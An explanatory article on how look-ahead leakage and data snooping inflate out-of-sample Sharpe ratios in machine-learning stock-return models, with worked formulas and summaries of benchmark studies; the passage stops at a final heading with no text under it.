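# Look-ahead leakage and data snooping in machine-learning asset pricing

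## What does an out-of-sample Sharpe ratio claim?

Empirical asset pricing is the study of why some assets earn higher average returns than others. Since the late 2010s, many researchers have treated this as a forecasting problem. They train a machine-learning model on decades of data about companies and their shares, use it to predict which stocks will do best next month, and then calculate what an investor who traded on those predictions would have earned. They usually summarize the result with the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return per unit of risk, calculated over years that the model did not train on.

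Look-ahead leakage and data snooping can both make an out-of-sample Sharpe ratio too high. Leakage occurs when information from the future gets into the model or its test. Snooping occurs when researchers try many models on the same data and report the one that did best. Either can make a model look skilled at forecasting, and readers cannot detect the problem from the ratio alone.

### The forecast

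Asset pricing models predict a stock's excess return, which is its return over a month minus the return an investor could have earned on a Treasury bill without the risk. Most of this work compares stocks with one another, so a good model ranks next month's winners above next month's losers, whether the market as a whole rises or falls. Only a small part of the return is predictable. Kelly and Xiu (2023) explain in *Financial Machine Learning* that traders compete to exploit any pattern in prices, so most price movements come from news that nobody could have forecast.

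The inputs are mostly characteristics, which are measurable properties of a firm or its stock, such as market value or return over the past year. A factor is the return of a portfolio built by sorting stocks on a characteristic, for example by buying stocks with a low price relative to book value and selling those with a high one.

The reference design comes from Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2018), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, which the *Review of Financial Studies* published in 2020. They took monthly returns for almost 30,000 US stocks from 1957 to 2016 and assembled 94 characteristics for each. They kept every characteristic on its own and also multiplied it by each of eight macroeconomic series, such as the Treasury-bill rate, so that the effect of past returns, say, could differ between a cheap market and an expensive one. With 74 industry indicators that makes 94 × 9 + 74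 = 920 predictors. The model is

$$r_{i,t+1} = g(z_{i,t}) + \varepsilon_{i,t+1},$$

where $z_{i,t}$ holds the 920 predictors for stock *i* at the end of month *t*, $\varepsilon$ is the unforecastable remainder, and $g$ is the function to learn, the same for all stocks. They compared thirteen methods of estimating $g$, from ordinary regression through decision trees to neural networks with one to five hidden layers (NN1 to NN5).

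A firm's annual accounting figures reach the public months after the year ends, so Gu and colleagues used quarterly figures only after a delay of at least four months and annual figures only after at least six.

They also split the sixty years into three consecutive periods. They fit the model's parameters on the first, the training sample. They use the second, the validation sample, to choose settings that training cannot determine, such as how heavily to penalise complexity, and keep those with the smallest forecast errors. Because the validation years also shape the model, only the last period, the test sample of 1987 to 2016, is properly out-of-sample. The researchers refit the model once a year and predict the following year. This is called a walk-forward test.

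Their statistical yardstick is the out-of-sample R-squared,

$$R^2_{oos} = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of squared forecast errors}}{\text{sum of squared excess returns}},$$

where a forecast error is the actual excess return minus the forecast, and both sums run over all stocks and months in the test sample. It compares the model with a forecast of zero for every stock. The best network scored 0.40% a month and a regression on three well-known characteristics 0.16%. Ordinary regression on all 920 predictors scored −3.46%, far worse than forecasting nothing. The benchmark matters a good deal. Against each stock's own historical average, which is a very poor forecast, every method would have gained about three percentage points, several times the best network's entire score. Other papers report the information coefficient instead, the correlation across stocks between predicted and realised returns.

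### The portfolio

An R-squared of 0.4% can still be useful because an investor can spread a small edge over hundreds of stocks. At the end of each month, Gu and colleagues form a long-short decile portfolio by ranking all stocks by predicted return, buying the top tenth, and selling short the bottom tenth (borrowing the shares and selling them, hoping to buy them back for less). *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning* (Barendse and Cheng, 2026) defines an equal-weighted version with weights of +10/*N* for each stock in the top tenth, −10/*N* for each stock in the bottom tenth, and zero for the rest, where *N* is the number of stocks. For their headline result, Gu and colleagues instead weight the stocks within each tenth by market value, which keeps tiny companies from dominating.

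Their best portfolio came from NN4, the network with four hidden layers. Over the thirty test years its top tenth earned 1.75% a month on average and its bottom tenth lost 0.52%. The monthly standard deviation of each tenth was above 7.5%, but that of the difference was only 5.80%, because much of the market's movement hits both sides and cancels. The Sharpe ratio divides the average excess return by its standard deviation. A long-short portfolio needs no net investment, so its return already counts as an excess return, and

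$$\text{Sharpe ratio} = \sqrt{12} \times \frac{2.26}{5.80} = 1.35.$$

Multiplying a monthly Sharpe ratio by √12 gives an annual one. This works because, over twelve months, the average return grows by a factor of 12 and the standard deviation by only √12, provided that monthly returns are independent. *Connecting Sharpe ratio and Student t-statistic, and beyond* (2018) calls the rule questionable when they are not. If good months tend to follow good months, a year is riskier than the rule implies and the annual Sharpe ratio is too high.

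The same procedure gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.61 for the three-characteristic regression, compared with 0.51 for holding the S&P 500 over those years. The result also depends on which stocks are included and how they are weighted. With equal weights, NN4 reached 2.45, and this fell to 1.69 when companies below the 20th percentile of New York Stock Exchange firms by size were excluded.

To judge whether 1.35 could be luck, we can compare it with its standard error. Thirty years give 360 monthly returns. If these are independent, the standard error of the annual ratio is roughly 0.19, so 1.35 is about seven standard errors from zero. This calculation ignores that the forecasts are estimates. Barendse and Cheng correct for this, and in the setting of Gu and colleagues the strongest long-short gains over market benchmarks remain significant. However, their method takes the predictors and the portfolio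 rule as given and assumes that the predictors contain only past information, so it can't detect a failure of either assumption.

Newer models have produced much higher Sharpe ratios. *Artificial Intelligence Asset Pricing Models* (Kelly, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2025) reports a ratio of 4.57 for 1968 to 2022, using 132 characteristics and a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. A plain neural network reached 4.31 and a standard six-factor model 1.05. The 4.57 isn't directly comparable with the 1.35 from Gu and colleagues, because the transformer model weights every stock to maximize the Sharpe ratio, while Gu and colleagues only sort stocks into tenths, and its test period starts nineteen years earlier. Much of the 4.57 also comes from small companies. When the researchers kept only the largest stocks, the transformer's ratio was 1.84.

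### What the investor must have known

The Sharpe ratio of 1.35 is a claim about a hypothetical investor. At the end of each month for thirty years from 1987, this investor applies the stated rule using only that month's information set, which is everything anyone could have known at the time of the trade. The average of the resulting returns before costs, divided by their standard deviation and annualised, is 1.35.

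The claim holds only if the predictor values and the fitted model at each date use no information from after that date. The researchers must also have chosen the rule, including the type of model and the list of predictors, without consulting the test returns. Look-ahead leakage violates the first requirement, and data snooping violates the second.

Testing on years after the training period does not rule out leakage. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Alpha Disappears*, point out that two backtests can use the same split but different information at the time of the trade. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, likewise distinguish "out of sample" from "point-in-time", which describes data or models containing only information available on a stated date. For example, a test on held-out years can still use revised accounting figures that the firm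 published only after the trade date.

At least one prominent result was due entirely to leakage. Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2023) trained a random forest, an average of many decision trees, to predict the errors in analysts' earnings forecasts. A strategy that traded on its predictions earned an alpha, meaning an average return that exposure to common factors does not explain, of 1.54% a month with a t-value of 5.84. Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa (2025), in *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited*, traced the result to look-ahead bias. The alpha disappeared once they removed the bias, and other machine-learning models did not restore it. The high t-value did not guard against this error because it only helps rule out chance, and the bias was systematic.

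Snooping is harder to trace to a single step, but the 1.35 reflects a mild case of it. The five networks had Sharpe ratios between 1.15 and 1.35, and the headline figure is the highest. An investor in 1987 could not have known which network would do best. Gu and colleagues also tested a rule that the investor could have followed. Each year, it used whichever method had predicted best in the validation years. The rule chose NN4 in one year out of thirty, and its portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 1.23. An equal mix of eleven methods had a ratio of 1.33. Picking the winner therefore added between 0.02 and 0.12, which is small. Readers can estimate this only because the paper reports more than its best model.

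Nobody could have placed trades that rely on leakage, because they depend on facts that did not yet exist or had not been published. With snooping, every trade was feasible, but an investor had no reason at the time to prefer the chosen rule to the others.

The 94 characteristics are a borderline case because academic researchers identified some of them only after the test period had begun. Each value may have been available in 1987 even if nobody yet had reason to look at it. Li, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that the literature has overlooked how machine-learning strategies perform in real time.

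### Costs and decay

A Sharpe ratio can be free of both faults and still disappoint the person who trades on it.

One reason is that the 1.35 is measured before trading costs, as the newsletter article *What Drives the Performance of Machine Learning Factor Strategies?* notes. Gu and colleagues report average turnover of about 127% a month for NN4, against 23% for a portfolio that sorts on company size. Commissions, bid-ask spreads, and fees for borrowing shares would all reduce the return. Deducting these costs would not show whether the forecasts were real, because it would not remove any leakage from the backtest.

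The other is decay. A pattern can be real for decades and then fade because investors learn about it and arbitrage it away, as Kelly and Xiu note. The transformer of Kelly and colleagues had a Sharpe ratio of 3.37 after 2002, down from 4.57 over the whole period, and the six-factor model had 0.80, down from 1.05. In Gu and colleagues' results, the short side of every portfolio is roughly flat after 2000. Decay makes the earlier returns a poor guide to the next ten years, even though it doesn't make them false.

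In practice the causes are hard to tell apart because each can make a strategy do worse live than in its backtest. Zhu and Cai cite the best-known evidence, from McLean and Pontiff (2016), who found that returns on published predictors fall after the original sample ends, and especially after publication. Zhu and Cai read this as consistent with both the original researchers having fitted noise and traders having since exploited whatever was real.

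### Loose words

The finance literature has no settled names for these problems. Gu and colleagues use reporting delays to guard against what they call "forward-looking bias", which most papers call "look-ahead bias". They mention "data snooping" when they explain why they kept small and low-priced stocks in the sample. The newsletter article calls choosing characteristics with hindsight a subtle form of look-ahead bias, although it is at least as much a selection problem.

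Look-ahead leakage means training or evaluating a model with information from outside the information set. Data snooping means using the same data to choose a model or signal and then to judge it. Data mining means searching many candidate predictors for ones that worked, and it becomes snooping when nobody accounts for the search.

The unit of that accounting is the trial, which is one model, setting or signal whose performance somebody looked at, whether or not they reported it. NN4 is one of twelve value-weighted portfolios that Gu and colleagues show side by side. The trials behind its inputs cannot be counted. Gu and colleagues cite one survey that lists 330 stock-level signals and another that lists 316 factors, and presume that far more predictors failed and were never published.

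## Why does a small leak produce a large Sharpe ratio?

The best networks of Gu and colleagues explained about 0.4% of the monthly variation in stock returns, and that was enough for a Sharpe ratio of 1.35. A leak that adds a similarly small amount of accuracy can produce a similarly large Sharpe ratio, because combining weak forecasts into a portfolio works the same way whether their accuracy comes from skill or from future prices.

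### From accuracy to return per unit of risk

Take a single asset first, such as a stock-market index. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, write its excess return as

$$r_{t+1} = \mu + x_t + \varepsilon_{t+1},$$

where $\mu$ is the long-run average, $x_t$ is the part that a predictor reveals in advance (zero on average), and $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ is the surprise. Their investor wants a high average return and dislikes variance. The best holding is then the expected return divided by $\gamma$ times the variance, where $\gamma$ measures the dislike of risk.

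An investor who cannot see $x_t$ holds the same amount every month and earns $S^2/\gamma$ on average, where $S$ is the asset's own Sharpe ratio. An investor who sees $x_t$ buys more in good months and less in bad ones. This investor also faces less uncertainty, because only $\varepsilon$ remains unknown, and earns on average

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{S^2 + R^2}{1 - R^2},$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the return's variance that $x_t$ accounts for. In both cases the average return is a squared Sharpe ratio divided by $\gamma$, so the informed investor's ratio is

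$$S^* = \sqrt{\frac{S^2 + R^2}{1 - R^2}}.$$

All quantities are per period, so a monthly $R^2$ goes with a monthly $S$, and annualising comes last. The formula counts only the unpredictable part of returns as risk, so it slightly overstates the Sharpe ratio when $R^2$ is large.

Campbell and Thompson put the monthly Sharpe ratio of US stocks since 1871 at 0.108, which makes $S^2$ about 1.2%. One of their forecasts, based on share prices relative to ten-year average earnings, had a monthly out-of-sample R-squared of 0.43%. Small as that is, it raises the investor's average return by 36%, which is 0.43% divided by 1.2%. Some of the gain is compensation for extra risk, so the annual Sharpe ratio rises by less, from 0.37 to 0.44. For the S&P 500, Gu and colleagues used the same formula to calculate that a monthly R-squared of 1.80% raises the Sharpe ratio from 0.51 to 0.71.

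When $S$ is close to zero, $S^*$ is roughly $R$, the correlation between forecast and return, so it grows with the square root of the R-squared. A daily R-squared of 1% means a correlation of 0.1 and an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.6. If the R-squared is a hundred times smaller, the Sharpe ratio is only ten times smaller.

### Many small bets

Stock pickers can also spread their forecasts over many stocks. *How many independent bets are there in an emerging market?* (Polakow and Gebbie, 2018) gives the textbook case of an investor who is right 60% of the time. The return-to-risk ratio is 0.2 for one bet, 0.45 for five and 0.90 for twenty. Expected profit grows with the number of bets, while risk grows only with its square root, because independent mistakes partly cancel.

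Richard Grinold turned this into the "fundamental law of active management" in 1989:

$$\text{Sharpe ratio} \approx \text{information coefficient} \times \sqrt{\text{breadth}}.$$

*Quant 4.0* (2023) defines breadth as the number of independent investment decisions in a year. Strictly, the fundamental law of active management concerns the information ratio, which measures return and risk relative to a benchmark. For a long-short portfolio with no benchmark, the information ratio equals the Sharpe ratio.

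With 500 independent bets a month, breadth is 6,000 a year, and its square root is about 77.5. Multiplying that by an information coefficient of 0.02 gives a Sharpe ratio of 1.55, and 0.03 gives 2.32. Raising the coefficient from 0.02 to 0.03 increases the variation explained from 0.04% to 0.09%, a change too small to see on a plot of forecasts against outcomes. But it adds 0.77 to the Sharpe ratio, which is more than the S&P 500's Sharpe ratio over the thirty test years.

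Real portfolios do much worse than the law implies. With the square root of the 0.40% R-squared as the information coefficient (0.063) and each of the roughly 6,200 stocks in an average month as a separate bet, the law gives a Sharpe ratio of 17. The actual Sharpe ratios were 1.35 and 2.45. The comparison is crude, since that R-squared also reflects forecasts of the market as a whole, but the biggest error is probably treating the bets as separate when stocks move together. When the oil price jumps, twenty bets on oil companies behave much like one, and their errors no longer cancel.

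Polakow and Gebbie tried to count the independent bets. They took about four years of daily returns on 41 of the most liquid stocks in Johannesburg, applied a standard rule of thumb to the correlations, and found no more than eight independent directions of movement. Using 41 instead of 8 in the law would more than double the ratio. A different rule of thumb would give a different count, but probably not one near 41.

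Qian and Hua (2004), in *Active Risk and Information Ratio*, point out that the information coefficient also changes from period to period. They therefore calculate the information ratio as the average coefficient divided by its standard deviation over time. This matches the original law only if the coefficient varies no more than sampling error requires, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ stocks. They tested 60 common strategies on US stocks from 1987 to 2003, each with a target of 5% annual risk. The realised risk averaged 7.7% and reached 13.1% in the worst case. The average overshoot alone would cut a Sharpe ratio by about a third.

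Suppose the coefficient averages 0.02 but its true value varies over time with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 500 stocks, the annual Sharpe ratio is then about 1.0 instead of 1.55, and adding more stocks cannot raise it above 1.4.

### A leak in pure noise

The seven-day average is the simplest case in which every bit of performance is false. Let daily returns be independent random draws with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Nothing can predict them. A researcher wants a smoothed measure of recent returns and computes

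$$f_t = \frac{1}{7}\left(r_{t-3} + r_{t-2} + \dots + r_{t+2} + r_{t+3}\right).$$

This is a centred average, which many software libraries produce if the user sets one option. It is a reasonable way to smooth a chart, but as a trading signal on day *t* it contains three returns that have not happened yet, including the next day's.

The covariance of $f_t$ with tomorrow's return is $\sigma^2/7$, because tomorrow is one of the seven terms and the other six are unrelated to it. The standard deviation of the average is $\sigma/\sqrt{7}$. The correlation is therefore

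$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2/7}{\sigma \cdot \sigma/\sqrt{7}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{7}} \approx 0.38.$$

Suppose the researcher now buys one unit when $f_t$ is positive and sells one unit short when it is negative. For normally distributed returns, the average daily profit is $\rho\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.30\,\sigma$. Because each position is one unit, the average squared profit is still $\sigma^2$, and the standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{1 - 0.30^2} \approx 0.95\,\sigma$. The daily Sharpe ratio is $0.30/0.95 \approx 0.32$. Multiplying by $\sqrt{252}$, the usual convention for daily data, gives an annual ratio of about 5.

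A trailing average over days *t*−6 to *t* contains no information about the next day's return, so its correlation with that return and its expected Sharpe ratio are both zero.

A longer window dilutes the leak, but slowly, because the correlation falls only with the square root of the window's length:

| Days in the centred average | Correlation with tomorrow's return | Days with the right sign | Annual Sharpe ratio |
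|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.38 | 62% | 5.0 |
| 21 | 0.22 | 57% | 2.8 |
| 61 | 0.13 | 54% | 1.6 |
| 253 | 0.06 | 52% | 0.8 |
| Any trailing average | 0 | 50% | 0 |

Tomorrow's return makes up less than 2% of the signal in the 61-day average, yet the strategy would still look respectable. These Sharpe ratios are all for trading one asset, and repeating the same mistake across several independent assets would multiply them by the square root of the number of assets. Zhang and colleagues include a leak of this kind in their controlled benchmark, where every rolling feature contains three future days.

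### More return at the same risk

In the example, the leak raises the average return without raising the standard deviation, whereas borrowing to bet more raises both in proportion and leaves the Sharpe ratio unchanged. The leaky strategy and the honest one hold positions of the same size in the same asset, so each day's gain or loss is the same size for both. The leak only changes which days are gains, raising the share of winning days from 50% to 62%. With a daily standard deviation of 1%, the average daily profit rises from zero to 0.30%, while the risk falls slightly, from 1% to 0.95%.

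*Signal Correlation, IC, and PnL Dependence* (Nunes, 2026) also shows that when a trader holds many stocks in proportion to a standardised signal, the profit on each date is the spread of returns across stocks times that date's information coefficient. The market determines the spread, so a leak can affect only the coefficient, which it raises on date after date.

That regularity also removes much of the strategy risk that Qian and Hua measured. A genuine signal has bad years, perhaps because too many investors crowd into it. The leak's correlation of $1/\sqrt{7}$ comes from how the researcher computed the average, so it is the same in a crash as in a boom. The extreme case is Qian and Hua's imaginary strategy with perfect foresight, which earns the same excess return every period and so has no active risk.

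### Why returns are so exposed

A leak matters most where forecasts made without it are poor. If a model already gets 95% of cases right, future information can improve it only a little. Return forecasts are much less accurate, and there is little data to improve them with. Kelly and Xiu point out that many questions in finance can be studied with only a few hundred monthly observations.

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) applies this reasoning to language models, which may remember events from their training data that took place after the forecast date. Of its three forecasting tasks, ranking stocks by return is the most sensitive to leakage, followed by predicting basketball players' salaries and then a legal task. Returns are so hard to predict from what was known at the time that a model with later knowledge gains a disproportionate advantage. In the legal task, suppressing the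 leakage did not reduce the quality of the predictions.

Training makes this worse because a learning algorithm puts weight on whatever predicts best in its sample. Among hundreds of predictors with correlations of 0.01 or 0.02, a contaminated one at 0.1 stands out, and a flexible model will rely heavily on it. If the test years contain the same contamination, that reliance looks like predictive skill.

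### How precisely can anyone measure a Sharpe ratio?

A Sharpe ratio is an estimate, since both the average return and the standard deviation come from a limited sample. Lo (2002) derived its sampling distribution in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*. For independent, normally distributed returns over $T$ periods, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1 + \tfrac{1}{2}S^2}{T}},$$

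where $S$ is again the ratio per period. To annualise the error, multiply by the same factor as the ratio. Returns with occasional crashes have a larger error than this when the ratio is positive.

A strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 over ten years of monthly returns has a monthly ratio of 0.29. With $T$ = 120, the standard error of the monthly ratio is 0.093, or 0.32 annualized. The 95% confidence interval for the annual ratio runs from about 0.4 to 1.6, so a decade of data barely separates a mediocre strategy from an excellent one. Switching to daily data hardly helps, because the annual error is close to one divided by the square root of the number of years, whatever the return frequency.

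A worthless strategy tested on ten years of data will therefore show a ratio above 0.6 about one time in forty, and the best of many worthless strategies will usually show more. But chance alone does not produce a ratio anywhere near 5. Over ten years, the ratio in the seven-day example is about fifteen standard errors above zero.

### When is a ratio too good?

A Sharpe ratio of 5 therefore comes from either a real and enormous edge or a mistake. Campbell and Thompson argue that investors should lean towards the mistake. They write that regressions with a large R-squared "would be too profitable to believe", and that anyone who finds one should ask why the profit is still available. To judge whether an $R^2$ is too large, they compare it with $S^2$, the squared Sharpe ratio of the asset being forecast. If the seven-day feature forecast the US stock market, its daily R-squared would be 14%,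 compared with a squared daily Sharpe ratio of about 0.06%. An investor who used it would earn about 300 times the average return of one who did not, which is implausible enough to reveal a mistake without reading the code.

This argument is strongest for large, liquid markets, where anyone who spots a pattern can trade on it in large amounts. It is weaker for small stocks, where a real pattern may survive because few investors can buy enough shares to make trading on it worthwhile, and Sharpe ratios before costs can be high without any leak. This could explain the transformer portfolio's ratio of 4.57, much of which comes from small companies. Campbell and Thompson also note that a larger R-squared is believable over longer horizons, because the squared Sharpe ratio grows with the horizon too.

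A very high Sharpe ratio is evidence of a leak, and the strength of that evidence depends on what the strategy trades and how often. A ratio of 5 from a daily rule on one index is close to proof. The same ratio from thousands of tiny stocks, before trading costs, is weaker evidence but still a reason to check the timing of every input.

A modest Sharpe ratio is much weaker evidence that a test is clean. The 61-day average had a ratio of 1.6 on pure noise, within the range that careful researchers report for real stocks. A leak that raises a true ratio of 1.0 to 1.4 does not make the result look suspicious, and with ten years of data the difference is about one standard error.

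## Which pipeline errors let the future in, and how much does each add?

A researcher can measure how much a leak adds to a Sharpe ratio by running the same backtest twice, once correctly and once with a single known mistake, and comparing the two ratios. Zhang and colleagues did this for five mistakes in the pipeline, the code that turns raw prices into features, forecasts, trades and a Sharpe ratio.

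None of the five errors changes the split by date. The split only determines which rows of data the model learns from, not what each row contains or the price at which the simulated investor buys.

### One change at a time

The data are daily prices and trading volumes from 2010 to 2024 for 439 members of the S&P 500 and 186 members of the CSI 300, an index of large mainland Chinese stocks. Each year from 2016 to 2024 is a test year in a walk-forward test.

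Zhang and colleagues compare six models. The simplest is a momentum rule, which ranks stocks by their return over the past 20 days and needs no training. The others are ridge regression (a linear regression that penalises large coefficients), LightGBM (a large set of decision trees), a small neural network that also uses data on related stocks, and two networks that read sequences of past days, an LSTM and a transformer. The trained models forecast returns over the next 5 or 20 trading days.

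Every day the backtest ranks all stocks by their scores and holds the top tenth in equal amounts. It takes no short positions, so the return includes the market's rises and falls. Trading costs 5 basis points, or 0.05% of the value traded. In the clean version, the features use data up to the close of day *t*, and the investor buys at the next morning's opening price.

The clean Sharpe ratios run from −0.20 to 0.93. With nine test years the standard error is about a third, so these figures say little about which model is best. They are there as a baseline. The researchers change one rule, keep the data, model, costs and test years the same, and call the difference in the Sharpe ratio the Leakage Gain. These are the gains for US stocks with five-day forecasts:

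| Model | Clean ratio | Features reach 3 days ahead | Trade at same day's open | Full-sample normalisation | Two-sided stock graph | Trade at same day's close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum rule | 0.49 | 0.00 | 5.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Ridge regression | 0.68 | 19.43 | 21.65 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| LightGBM | 0.57 | 20.11 | 22.83 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Graph network | 0.33 | 18.83 | 21.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
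| LSTM | 0.25 | 4.67 | 4.26 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Transformer | −0.20 | 9.19 | 6.09 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.41 |

Across both markets and both horizons, reaching ahead and trading at the same day's open add between 4.26 and 26.16 for the trained models. The other three errors add between −0.31 and 0.48.

With a Sharpe ratio of 20, the average daily gain is about 1.26 times the standard deviation of daily gains, so if the gains are roughly normal, the strategy makes money on nine days out of ten. No legitimate strategy that holds large stocks from one day to the next performs nearly that well.

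### Features that contain the trade's own profit

Both large gains arise because the features contain part of the return that the trade later earns.

| Version | Latest data in the features | Purchase price | First day's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Close of day *t* | Open of day *t*+1 | Open of *t*+1 to open of *t*+2 |
| Features reach ahead | Day *t*+3 | Open of day *t*+1 | Open of *t*+1 to open of *t*+2 |
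| Same-day open | Close of day *t* | Open of day *t* | Open of *t* to open of *t*+1 |
| Same-day close | Close of day *t* | Close of day *t* | Close of *t* to close of *t*+1 |

Many features are rolling statistics, such as a five-day average. In the clean version, the window ends on day *t*. The first error shifts every window forward to end on day *t*+3. Three of the days in a five-day window then lie in the future, including the day the investor holds the stock. A seven-day window becomes the centred average from the noise example.

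A different error is to compute features from data through the close of day *t* and then trade at that day's open. The features would be valid for a trade on day *t*+1, but the high, low, close and volume of day *t* aren't known at its open. The backtest can therefore select a stock because it closed far above its open, buy it at the opening price, and count the day's gain as profit.

The momentum rule helps separate the two. The first error adds nothing because the rule's 20-day return isn't among the features it moves. Trading at the same day's open adds 5.4 in the US and 6.3 in China, because the move from the open to the close of day *t* is part of both the 20-day return and the trade's profit. The rule can't give that day more weight than the other nineteen in its score, whereas ridge regression can, and it gains about four times as much.

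Zhang and colleagues also tested this explanation with ridge regression in the 2024 test year. They altered all the data after a cutoff date but kept the earlier history and the returns to be forecast the same. The clean model's scores did not change. Those of the model with forward-reaching features moved by 3.06 on a normalised scale in the US and by 2.41 in China, so that model was using future data. They then replaced the day's high, low, close and volume with values available at the open. This barely affected the clean model, but the Sharpe ratio of the version that traded at the same day's open fell by 35.35 in the US and 20.43 in China.

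Each of the two errors raises the ratio in all nine test years for every trained model in both markets, except in one LSTM setting, where trading at the same day's open raises it in eight. For ridge regression with five-day forecasts in the US, the average yearly gain from forward-reaching features is 25.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 21.1 to 29.3.

High trading costs would not expose the errors either. Leakage makes ridge regression with five-day forecasts turn over more of its portfolio, because its rankings follow each day's news. But at 50 basis points a trade, ten times the standard charge, the contaminated versions still have Sharpe ratios of about 14.7, compared with −2.43 for the clean US version.

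### Errors that barely register

Models often work better when features have similar scales, so researchers subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation. Calculating both from the training years alone avoids leakage. Full-sample normalisation also uses the test years, which is a textbook leak, but it adds 0.00 to ridge regression in all four settings.

Future data enter only through two numbers per feature, which are the same for every stock on every date, so the model can't use them to predict which stock will rise. LightGBM is almost unaffected too, because decision trees depend only on the order of the values, which rescaling doesn't change.

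The result would probably not hold for every kind of scaling. If a researcher divides each stock's price by its highest price between 2010 and 2024, a value of 1 in 2019 means that the stock will not trade higher through 2024, which would help a model predict its returns. The benchmark doesn't test this kind of scaling.

The stock graph links each company to the peers whose returns move most closely with its own, and the model uses averages of those peers' features. The clean version recomputes the links each month from the 252 trading days before the month begins. The contaminated version uses 126 days on either side of the month's first trading day. Future returns therefore help determine the peers, but the peers' features still come from the past. A bank's closest peers are mostly other banks in both windows.

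Strictly, nobody can feed a day's closing price into a model and also buy at that close. But the model still forms its score before any of the trade's profit occurs. The error only credits the investor with the overnight return between the close and the next morning's open, and a trader who ran the model a few minutes before the close could earn nearly the same return. One night matters little for a five-day or 20-day forecast, but it could matter much more for a signal that fades within hours.

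Zhang and colleagues call these three errors weak in most settings. They are weak next to a gain of 20, but less clearly so next to the differences that researchers publish. With 20-day forecasts in the US, the two-sided graph raises the graph network's ratio by 0.32, from 0.51 to 0.83. In the work of Kelly and colleagues, the transformer beat a plain neural network by only 0.26, so a gain of 0.32 would be enough to change the ranking of two models.

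It is uncertain whether the 0.32 comes from the leak. The same change lowers the LSTM's ratio by 0.23 and 0.18 in China, which a leak should not do, so some of the movement is probably noise from training the networks. The researchers give confidence intervals only for the two large errors. Averaged over the four non-linear models, the three small errors add between −0.01 and 0.11 in each market. These results rule out large effects from the small errors in this setting, but they aren't precise enough to distinguish a gain of 0.1 from zero.

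### Limits of the benchmark

The large gains come from deliberately extreme errors, in which every rolling feature extends three days into the future for every stock throughout the sample. A real mistake is more likely to affect only one feature or to shift a series by a single day. Readers therefore can't use these gains to work out how much to deduct from a published Sharpe ratio or how often such errors occur.

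The LSTM and the transformer gain much less from the leak than ridge regression does, possibly because they were trained too little rather than because sequence networks resist leaks. Both networks made one pass over at most 12,000 training examples, and the paper lists no such cap for ridge regression or LightGBM. A network that has learned little from its data will also have learned little from the leak, so longer training might well close the gap.

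The benchmark covers large stocks, daily prices and long-only portfolios. Most models in the asset-pricing literature use monthly returns and accounting figures, where the typical mistake is to use a figure before the firm has published it. The benchmark does not test for this. It also changes one rule at a time, while a real pipeline might contain several errors whose joint effect need not equal the sum of their separate effects. The choice of stocks may also introduce hindsight, but that cannot explain the difference between the clean and contaminated runs, because both use the same stocks.

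### The same errors in other experiments

Bhand and Joshi (2026), in *The Illusion of Alpha*, worked mainly with artificial data, which let them control the true amount of predictability. They simulated 30 stocks over ten years, including price jumps and companies that disappear, and traded long-short portfolios based on three types of classifier. When the rolling window used to rescale each feature extended 16 days into the future, the Sharpe ratios rose from 0.15–0.57 to 1.15–2.84. XGBoost, a tree method similar to LightGBM, gained the most.

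Scaling with the full-sample mean and standard deviation made little difference here too. The contrast fits the explanation above, because a window that ends 16 days ahead moves with each stock's near future, whereas a full-sample mean is constant.

The gains are far smaller than those of Zhang and colleagues. Part of the gap probably comes from the number of bets, since by the fundamental law, having 439 stocks instead of 30 could alone multiply a ratio by up to 3.8. The smaller figures are more worrying in practice, because ratios of 1.15 or 2.84 look plausible.

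Bhand and Joshi also tested random K-fold validation, which divides the observations into random groups and tests the model on each group after training it on the others. The model therefore trains on dates after the ones it predicts. This raised XGBoost's ratio from 0.17 to 1.75.

A leak can make a strategy look worse as well as better. Chan and Lee (2026), in *QuantCortex*, replayed fixed portfolio decisions for US sector funds and country funds from 2018 to 2025, but credited each new portfolio with the return that ended at the moment of the decision. In their two-asset example, asset A has just risen from 100 to 110, asset B has just fallen from 100 to 90, and neither price moves again. Buying either asset at that point earns nothing, but with the timing error, buying A appears to make 10% and buying B appears to lose 10%.

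The same thing happened with the sector funds. A reversal rule buys whatever fell most in the past five days, and the error counts those losses in the rule's returns. Its Sharpe ratio dropped from 0.439 to 0.055. A momentum rule's Sharpe ratio rose from 0.494 to 0.526, although the uncertainty range for that change includes zero. Chan and Lee's trained model, a set of boosted trees, fell from 0.529 to 0.409, which put it below the momentum rule.

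Chan and Lee's model learned from correctly timed data, and the mistake came afterwards, in the bookkeeping. The benchmark's trained models show large positive gains because they also train on the mistimed data and learn which bets the error makes profitable. They buy today's losers or winners, whichever the faulty rule makes profitable.

Contamination can also enter through the target, the values that the forecast has to match. Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, give the example of wavelet denoising, a way of smoothing a price series that they describe as common in published stock-prediction work. Smoothing the training target is legitimate, but if researchers also smooth the test prices, they measure how well the model tracks prices at which nobody could trade.

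Sitaula and Opitz's own forecasts of the S&P 500's next daily close, made without smoothing, had errors of about 55 index points. Predicting that tomorrow's close will equal today's gave an error of 53.16, lower than all five of their linear regressions. Smoothing the test prices and reporting only the best of many training runs can lower the error to about 34 without improving the forecasts. This 20-point reduction is in forecast error, so it cannot be compared with the Sharpe ratio gains above.

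### Can software find these errors?

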